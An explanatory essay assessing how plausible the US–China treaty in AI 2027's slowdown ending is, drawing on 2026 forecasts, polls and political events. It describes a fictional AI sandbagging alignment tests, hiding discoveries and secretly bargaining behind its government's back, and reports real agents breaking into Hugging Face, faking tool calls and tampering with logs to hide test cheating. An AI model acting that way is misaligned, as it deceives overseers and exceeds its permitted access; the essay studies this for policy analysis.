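# The US–China treaty in the AI 2027 slowdown ending: how it comes about and how plausible each step is

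## What the scenario says and when the treaty is signed

AI 2027 is a scenario forecast that describes, date by date, how artificial intelligence might develop over a few years and how governments and companies might respond. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published it on April 3, 2025. The story opens in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee in the United States must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and in 2030 an AI kills almost all of humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pulls back, the United States later makes a treaty with China, and people eventually settle the solar system.

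Under that treaty, both countries replace their AI chips with ones that can run only AI systems that comply with it. The two governments agree to it in July 2028. Two superintelligent AI systems, far more capable than the best humans in every field, work out the terms, and one of them does so without the Chinese government's knowledge.

### Who wrote the scenario, and how

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In a shorter scenario written in 2021, he foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean studied computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. The authors' short biographies on the scenario's website list AI research, forecasting and AI policy, but no work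 on arms control or Chinese politics.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They began with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies and decide how to respond to events, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance specialists. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they chose a concrete scenario because it gives people a place to start, since they can argue about whether a particular event would happen.

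The authors finished the race ending first, and they report that they were not aiming at any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending, which contains the treaty, as a new branch from roughly the same premises, because they wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end." They therefore had a kind of outcome in mind when they wrote the treaty, which is a reason to examine each step closely. It does not make the steps contrived, since the stated aim of the whole scenario is predictive accuracy, and the authors add that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They did recommend a US–China deal later, in July 2026, under the name Plan A, which Alexander calls "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

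AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores for those two years. From 2027 on, AI systems in the scenario speed up AI research, and those trends change. The treaty comes a year and a half into that period.

### Terms, companies and models

*Compute* is the processing power of AI chips. Developers use it to train and run models, so a country's share of the world's compute limits how capable its AI systems can become and how many copies can work at once. The scenario uses two fictional companies in place of the leading real ones. OpenBrain, the American leader, has 20% of the world's AI-relevant compute in August 2027, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent leads a merged Chinese effort, and China as a whole has 10%.

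A model is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its developers tried to train into it. OpenBrain writes its intended goals and rules into a document called the Spec and trains each model to follow it. But the training also rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few checkable areas it rewards answers that only look honest as much as honest ones. In September 2027 this process produces Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and treats the Spec roughly as a profit-minded executive treats regulation. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself.

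The *AI R&D progress multiplier* measures how much AI speeds up the invention of better AI algorithms:

multiplier = algorithmic progress in a week with AI help ÷ algorithmic progress in a week without it

A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more compute. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of ordinary human research. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human research, it would halve every 3.65 days with a multiplier of 100, until the researchers hit the same diminishing returns that humans would have hit years later.

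A few months matter so much in the story because AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress. In August 2027 the American multiplier is 25 and the Chinese one is 10. By February 2028 they are 200 and 150. At 200, one month brings more than sixteen years of ordinary algorithmic progress, if there is that much left to find.

After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a series of models called Safer. Safer-1 is weaker than Agent-4 and still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people would notice if it plotted. Safer-2, which arrives in January 2028, is aligned. Safer-3 follows in February and outdoes top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-4 arrives in April, is superintelligent, and advises the American negotiators. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is secretly misaligned. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design Consensus-1, an AI whose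 top priority is enforcing the US–China treaty. No later order or retraining can override that priority.

### The path to the treaty

The table follows the slowdown ending as Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it, with the shared part of the story from August to October 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2027 | China fears losing the race and wants an arms control treaty. Its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. |
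| September 2027 | OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate an internal memo arguing that Agent-4 is working against them. |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. |
| November 2027 | The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. |
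| December 2027 | China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. Diplomats debate several options. The outcome is "Nothing." |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 sets out three strategies: do nothing, race, or make a deal. The President rejects the deal and chooses to race. |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain completes Safer-4. |
| June 2028 | At a summit, the Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. The Chinese run tests that clear it, and the talks stall. |
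| July 2028 | DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. The two systems draft a public treaty as cover for it, and both governments accept the public version. |
| August 2028 | Chip factories convert to treaty-compliant chips, and both countries begin replacing the chips in their datacenters, a process of several months. |
| About 2030 | Protests in China turn into a bloodless coup, which the AI systems on both sides have planned for years. The Communist government falls. |

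Human diplomacy fails repeatedly before anything is signed. China's approach in August goes unanswered, the December debate produces no agreement, the President turns down a deal in February, and the June summit ends in mutual suspicion. The public outcry over the leaked memo leads to a domestic slowdown, not directly to the treaty. The agreement comes nine months after the leak, and for most of that time the American government is trying to win the AI race.

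### Why many readers place the treaty in 2027

In the slowdown ending, the US and China reach no agreement of any kind in 2027, so summaries that date the treaty to late that year are wrong.

No treaty is signed in the December 2027 chapter, which is titled "A US-China Deal?". China wants to slow down, both countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement, and diplomats are considering several institutional models, including an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. AI 2027 describes the main obstacle as political. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology to expose cheating by the other. The United States responds by tightening its export controls.

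The name "slowdown ending" refers to the committee's vote in October 2027, which binds one American company, but it adds to the confusion by sounding like something two countries might have negotiated. In the debate before that vote, opponents of a slowdown bring up an "eleventh-hour treaty" with China as one of two ways to keep America's lead from disappearing. The other is sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes. The participants consider both options extreme and unlikely.

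The race ending has a treaty too. In November 2027, China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American President declines because the United States is ahead. An agreement follows in 2029, in a chapter called "The Deal," which is also the title of the slowdown ending's July 2028 chapter. Both agreements involve an AI named Consensus-1. But in the race ending both negotiating systems are misaligned, the agreement is a sham at humanity's expense, and Consensus-1 later releases the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. Readers of both endings can easily mistake the 2027 offer, the 2028 treaty and the 2029 sham for one event.

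The signing date determines what kind of agreement the treaty would be. In December 2027, the two countries' AI systems are about equally capable, although OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. Human diplomats would negotiate a treaty then, relying on inspection methods that neither side trusts. By July 2028, the United States has pulled ahead again, and the negotiators on both sides are superintelligent AIs. Evidence that governments sometimes manage arms control under pressure is much more relevant to the December version than to the July one, which depends on what the two AIs could offer each other and whether both governments would accept the result.

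### How the authors' own dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* bases its chronology on when AI systems become good enough to take over AI research, a date its authors have re-estimated several times. In a note dated November 22, 2025, added to the online edition, they explained that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities. Press reports have often described the revisions as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027, which the authors never made.

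In July 2025 they had added a note that their updated model added a year and a half to the median forecast for a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding faster and more cheaply. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December 2025 they fixed an incorrectly generated graph of coding ability and noted that Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 at publication.

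The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the two main forecasters' median estimates of when AGI will arrive, with AGI here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
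| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved the median forecasts about a year and a half earlier, reversing the earlier trend, chiefly because AI coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. The three forecasters' median dates for AI fully automating coding still differed widely: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

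The latest forecast, of November 10, 2026, moved much further. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level five months ahead of the scenario. All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone that Agent-4 reaches in September 2027, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

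In the slowdown ending, the treaty comes ten months after Agent-4 and five months after Safer-3, the first aligned model in the story to meet the authors' definition of AGI. If those gaps stay the same, Kokotajlo's median forecast from January 2026 would have put the treaty in about May 2031, and Lifland's in June 2035. A superhuman researcher arriving during 2027 would put it between late 2027 and late 2028. The scenario's treaty date of July 2028 falls inside that range, so it is no longer early on the authors' current view.

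The gaps might not stay the same, though. AI 2027 said at publication that the climb from automating most research engineering to surpassing humans at everything, which takes up 2027 in the story, could plausibly go five times faster or slower. Faster algorithmic progress would not by itself speed up committee votes, summits or the conversion of chip factories, and the American electoral calendar is fixed. In the story, the Vice President is trailing badly in March 2028, and the treaty helps to win the November election. At 90% of the scenario's pace from its publication onward, the treaty would slip to about the month of that election. At 70%, it would fall in late 2029, too late to affect it. In that case the rejected deal and the failed summit would also slip into 2029, so the President who took office that January would be responsible for all three. A later date would also give engineers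 more time to build inspection equipment that both governments might trust.

The November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters want one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating with China, so the talks would come before superintelligence instead of after it.

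## Step one: a leaked memo leads to a vote to slow down

In the slowdown ending, a committee of ten votes 6–4 in October 2027 to set aside the world's most capable AI because they suspect it of working against them. Had they declined, the story would have become the race ending, so the treaty of July 2028 depends on this vote.

Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to have thought a vote to slow down was the less likely result, since they based the race ending on what they found most plausible.

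### The evidence and the memo

The case against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Agent-3, the older model that tests it, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its internal workings. Noise should make a model perform worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. OpenBrain's probes, which look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, raise alarms when copies of Agent-4 think about deception or an AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The alignment team also builds misaligned models to practise on, but its methods cannot reliably detect or correct them.

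The practice models show only that the team could miss a scheming AI, and probes give false alarms. Less worried colleagues add that Agent-3 is monitoring Agent-4 on secure computers, so even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm. In September, the concerned researchers write an internal memo arguing that OpenBrain should shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

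Real evidence could easily be this ambiguous, because researchers are losing the ability to read what models think. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that humans could not clearly interpret (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, replied, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

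### The leak and the backlash

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. By then, leaking from OpenBrain is hard. Since May, some employees sympathetic to AI safety have lost their jobs under a Pentagon requirement for security clearances, for fear that they would talk to outsiders, and since August the government has been wiretapping staff. But one person is enough to leak the memo, and the whole alignment team knows about it.

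Besides the suspected misalignment, the newspaper reports tests showing that Agent-4 is extremely skilled at persuasion and at designing biological weapons, and could automate most white-collar jobs. OpenBrain was already unpopular, with 25% of Americans approving of it and 60% disapproving in July, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have been stoking hostility to AI for years. People can be angry about the article without understanding misalignment, which makes the backlash easier to believe but also means that the public does not agree on what it wants. After the vote, some people demand a complete shutdown while others want to race faster.

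Foreign governments protest too. American allies learn that Washington had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. These protests probably matter least, since AI 2027 attributes the vote to public pressure and the committee's own fears.

Max Harms, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that the article would have such an effect. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he predicts that "a bunch of Very Serious People" would call the *Times* hyperbolic. He also expects that OpenBrain's publicists would offer a calmer account, the President would be making other news, and many people would answer that America has to beat China.

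### How the pressure reaches the committee

Congress decides very little in the story and never passes a law that halts or limits AI development. It subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. After the vote to slow down, Congress passes payments for displaced workers, similar to those made during the COVID pandemic.

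The backlash prompts the White House to act. Officials were already nervous before the leak because the speed of AI progress had repeatedly surprised them. They now worry that the AI is misaligned, that one private company is becoming too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. In response, they expand the government's existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, made up of government employees and company leaders. This requires no new law. They also consider replacing the company's chief executive, but back down when its employees protest.

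At the committee, the researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be hostile. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away the American lead. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. If the government holds fewer than six of the ten seats, at least one person from OpenBrain has to vote to slow down their own company.

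The result is easier to accept because the White House does not have to be convinced about misalignment. It has other reasons to want control of OpenBrain. Harms, who doubts much else in the slowdown ending, also finds an oversight committee plausible, although he expects fear of China to be the reason.

The vote also commits OpenBrain to less than the word "slowdown" suggests. OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which its half a million copies had been communicating. The copies then have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models search for lies. Researchers question copies in isolation, and contradictions between their answers reveal that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how to read an AI's internal workings. OpenBrain switches it off only after this. A committee that would refuse to give up its best model on circumstantial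 evidence might still agree to a few weeks of checking.

### Public concern and political priority

After the leak in the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name that problem in an open-ended question. In its results for January to July 2026, the closest category, "advancement of computers/technology," reached 1% in April and was lower in the other six months (Gallup, 2026). Some people who worry about AI may have answered "unemployment" or "jobs" instead, but that category never rose above 3%.

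Harms takes the 20% as a sign that "the vast majority of people still aren't taking it seriously." That understates public concern, since respondents can take a problem seriously without ranking it first. Apart from complaints about the government, immigration was the only problem to reach 20% in those seven months. It did so in February and had fallen to 12% by July.

A better reason for doubt is how fast the share of Americans naming AI would have to rise. In the scenario, it reaches 20% within weeks of a newspaper article. Between February and April 2026, the share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 1% to 8%, and the share naming war in general rose from 1% to 5%, so a real war added at most about 12 points in two months. AI would probably start above 1%, because by autumn 2027 in the story it is already threatening white-collar jobs, but the jump would still be unusual.

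Concern about AI is far more common than these figures suggest:

- 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to an October poll by AP-NORC that Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported.
- Seven in ten oppose the construction of an AI data center in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it, as Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found for Gallup in the spring.
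- 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year, in a Gallup survey that Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, described in September.

None of these questions makes people weigh AI against their other worries. When Gallup asked voters before the November 2026 midterm elections which issues mattered most, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

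The vote in the story may not depend on voters making AI a top priority, however. Only 8% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too slowly, and majorities of both parties thought it was developing too fast. Given current opinion, a president who slowed AI down would annoy few voters, but not many are demanding it. The officials' own fears would therefore have to influence the committee's decision more than the story suggests.

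### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI openly did much of what the fictional researchers only suspect Agent-4 of doing. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to test their hacking skills. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate hearing that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test, and they spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

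METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation in August. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), it covered about 1,300 very long transcripts, and in at least 96 of them agents had successfully faked tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. The major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The AI that investigators used to help with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and presented its conclusions with too much confidence. This counts against the story, in which Agent-3 has to catch a much more capable model.

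OpenAI also limited the scope of the outside investigation. Fortune (2026) quoted the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who said the public would be furious if a manufacturer set such limits after a plane crash. The article called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

This is stronger evidence than anything in the fictional memo because it includes a victim, a record of what the agents did and a report by outsiders. But it was less frightening. METR concluded that the agents' actions were mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored, and nobody had to imagine them taking over the company. In the story, by contrast, the suspicion arrives together with news of biological weapons and mass unemployment.

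### What changed in Washington

Members of both parties reacted. In August, 51 House Democrats called for hearings and signed letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on September 10, which *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) revealed that morning. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over documents (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026). He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The investigation goes a little beyond the story, where the opposition party leads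 the attack, because Hawley is a Republican subcommittee chairman and the president is also a Republican.

Hawley invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the September hearing, but Altman declined. In the story, Congress uses subpoenas, which are much harder to refuse.

The senators who did attend had the same argument about slowing down that the fictional committee has a year later. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that a slowdown would put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

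Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Congress never passes such a halt in the story. The real bill also seems unlikely to pass, because even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have repeatedly failed in Congress. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged lawmakers to use their inquiries to prepare meaningful regulation. So far they have mostly asked questions, as they do in the story.

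The White House did less than its fictional counterpart. In early August it met with the leading AI companies and agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of their most advanced models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The break-in may have added urgency, but President Trump had already called for such a framework in June, and the meeting was meant to clear up confusion about the rules. The framework concerns the release of models, while the fictional committee decides whether a company may use a model internally. The OpenAI agents were also running internally when they broke out.

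Trump's own statements were inconsistent. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation."

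The government can act quickly. On June 12, a month before the break-in, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. This supports the scenario's assumption that a president can restrain an AI company without waiting for Congress. After the break-in, Trump had the means to do something similar to OpenAI but showed little sign of wanting to.

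Nothing like the Oversight Committee exists yet. The nearest official body may be the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must meet quarterly, study where AI is heading and its risks, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It advises the government and has no role inside any company.

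On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." On November 16 the state of California also sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A court order could eventually force OpenAI to change how it tests its agents, but lawsuits usually take years, and in the story the committee votes within weeks of the leak.

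Even the Senate hearing came at least eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold, so the same delay in October 2027 would allow nearly eight years of progress at the ordinary pace. By then Agent-4 could have finished its successor.

### What insiders did

OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, so no one had to leak it. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also spoke publicly, asking Washington in a letter to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety.

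The scenario's secrecy therefore seems exaggerated for now, though it could return. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust," saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

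Whoever is right, OpenAI dismissed three researchers like those who write the memo in the story. The three said they feared that the company's messages about their firing had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who cannot object internally may be more likely to go to a newspaper, or they may keep quiet. Outside scrutiny of OpenAI continued after the dismissals, and California filed its suit five weeks later.

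### Would leaders take misalignment seriously?

Harms's more serious objection is that he does not see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as the leaders in the slowdown ending do. In his experience, how much people worry about it depends heavily on what they already believed. Political leaders are used to leading humans, so he expects them to conclude that "we just need better oversight" when they may need a fundamentally different kind of AI. Better oversight is the chief executive's compromise in the story, and it would probably appeal to any committee member who wanted to look responsible without losing to China. Harms also expects the warnings to be so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them.

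He is tentative about the point on leaders, and allows that people with an engineer's outlook, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence them. Some technical leaders have moved toward favoring a slowdown. Mink reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that in September Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face, called for coordinated limits. Pachocki argued that companies had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed. If someone like him sat on the Oversight Committee, a sixth vote from inside the company would be easier to imagine.

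The events of 2026 also count against Harms's prediction that "only AI alignment researchers" would care when AI agents tried to escape their datacenters and lied to their operators. Senators from both parties and the state of California cared. Harms has been more accurate about the President, though. Two months after hundreds of agents had coordinated a real attack, Trump was still calling the fear of extinction a hoax, and the official response was voluntary review.

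Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On Ross Douthat's podcast in 2025, Douthat asked him almost the same question that the committee faces, which was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said. He wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if it didn't.

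Some critics consider this answer proof that AI 2027 failed with its most important reader, because it was meant to make him think about losing control of AI and he came away thinking about the arms race. Others find it encouraging that a vice president treated a pause as conceivable at all, since competition with China has shaped technology policy in Washington for more than a decade.

Vance's words fit both readings, but his reason for hesitating matters more than his openness. Committee members who oppose a slowdown make the same argument, and Ernst repeated it in the Senate after the break-in. Evidence that China was also slowing down might answer that argument, but the committee has none in October 2027, and a stronger case that Agent-4 is misaligned would not answer it.

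A larger shock could still change minds. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that political will is what a slowdown lacks, and that it could appear rapidly if AI caused mass unemployment or spread weapons of mass destruction. The *Times* article in the story warns of both. The break-in brought neither, so the fictional leak might succeed even though the break-in had only a modest effect on the White House. But the break-in does show that a government can learn of serious AI misbehaviour, have the legal tools to intervene and choose to do little.

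### Signs to watch for

The most telling sign that this step could happen would be a company that stopped using its best model internally even though the evidence of a problem was incomplete and a competitor was close behind. Nearly everything else in this step has at least a partial precedent in 2026.

| Part of the step | Signs that it is happening | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Outside investigators get full access and find models sabotaging safety research | Companies limit what investigators may examine |
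| Disclosure | Employees keep taking their concerns to evaluators, Congress and the press | Companies fire more safety researchers, and the rest stop objecting |
| Public anger | AI reaches double digits in Gallup's question about the most important problem | AI stays near 1% there, although most people tell pollsters they are worried |
| Congress | Committees subpoena executives and alignment researchers | Executives keep declining invitations without consequence |
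| White House | The President treats misalignment as a danger, and officials gain a say over how companies use models internally | Government review stays voluntary and covers only the release of models |
| Decision | A company or government body restricts a suspect model before it has proof | The company adds monitoring and carries on at nearly full speed |

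## Step two: the United States slows down and tries to keep its advantage

Because of the committee's 6–4 vote, OpenBrain loses its lead over China within about two months. Agent-4 was speeding up algorithmic progress seventyfold before OpenBrain shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds it up only twentyfold, while DeepCent, only two months behind, continues at full speed. In November 2027 the President responds by moving most of the compute of five American rivals to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again.

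That fivefold advantage is the main reason China wants a deal, and it is also why Washington sees little need for one.

### How OpenBrain loses its lead

Safer-1 is slower by design. OpenBrain builds it on the older Agent-2 and leaves out "neuralese," the streams of numbers that Agent-4 reasons in and that people cannot read. Safer-1 has to reason in English, which makes it easier to supervise but less capable, because a written word carries far less information than neuralese can.

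With Agent-4, whose multiplier is 70, OpenBrain makes 70 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in one month, or nearly six years' worth. With Safer-1, whose multiplier is 20, it makes 20 months' worth. OpenBrain therefore gives up about four years of ordinary progress for every month it uses Safer-1 instead. Meanwhile, DeepCent is approaching the position OpenBrain held in September, when Agent-4's multiplier was about 50. If DeepCent stayed two months behind, it would reach 50 in November, more than double Safer-1's multiplier.

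AI 2027 also gives enough detail to estimate how far the slowdown sets OpenBrain back. Safer-2, which arrives in January 2028, performs about as well as the October version of Agent-4, so OpenBrain needs roughly three months to get back to where it was. Its lead was two months, so DeepCent would end up a month ahead at full speed, but American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by about 25% by December. At three-quarters speed, it would make two and a quarter months of progress in three months, leaving the two companies almost level, as they are in the December chapter.

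The United States probably gives up less than the drop from 70 to 20 suggests. Agent-4 was hiding its best discoveries and planning a successor loyal to itself, so some of its faster research would have served Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

Max Harms of MIRI expects that if either country stopped and went back to an earlier model, it would "actively get leapfrogged." He also doubts that a pause by both countries would hold, because people who wanted to go faster would take the models abroad and start new projects there. In the story, OpenBrain does lose its lead, but it recovers because it has more chips.

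### Five times the compute

In August 2027, White House officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take datacenters from trailing American companies if China threatens the US lead. The President carries out the plan in November, after negotiating with the companies' leaders.

| | OpenBrain | Other US companies | China | OpenBrain's advantage over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
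| After the transfer | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute both before and after the transfer, but afterward a single project controls 50% of the world's total. The other 20% stays where it is because those chips are in small clusters, serve critical purposes or would be too hard to secure.

Compute matters so much at this stage because AI systems do all the research in both countries, and they need chips both to run and to test their ideas. In September, OpenBrain was running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress sped up only about fiftyfold because the copies had to share the compute for experiments. A company with five times the compute can run five times as many experiments.

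The five-to-one ratio depends heavily on the numbers used to calculate it. The 10% is China's entire share of the world's compute, and DeepCent was using only about three-quarters of that in August. Counting only what DeepCent was using would make the advantage closer to seven to one. But if China had 15% of the world's compute, the advantage would fall to 3.3 to one. If the President also moved only half as much compute as planned, it would fall to 2.3 to one, barely better than before the transfer.

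### From December to February

In February 2028, Safer-3's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent-1's is 150, so the gap between the two countries grows by about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress every month.

By then American sabotage is slowing China's progress by 40%, counting the time China spends defending itself. AI 2027 does not specify whether DeepCent-1's multiplier of 150 already includes this. If it does not, China's effective multiplier is 90, and the gap grows by about nine years a month. If it does, DeepCent-1 would have a multiplier of 250 without the sabotage and would be outpacing Safer-3 with a fifth of the compute. The first reading fits the rest of the story much better, since AI 2027 attributes the American recovery to compute.

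Even on that reading, the extra chips add surprisingly little speed. Between August and February, OpenBrain's compute grows from twice DeepCent's to five times, but its speed rises only from about twice DeepCent's to 2.2 times. Elsewhere in the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a cluster with 5% of the compute would do research roughly 5% as fast. That rule would leave DeepCent much further behind.

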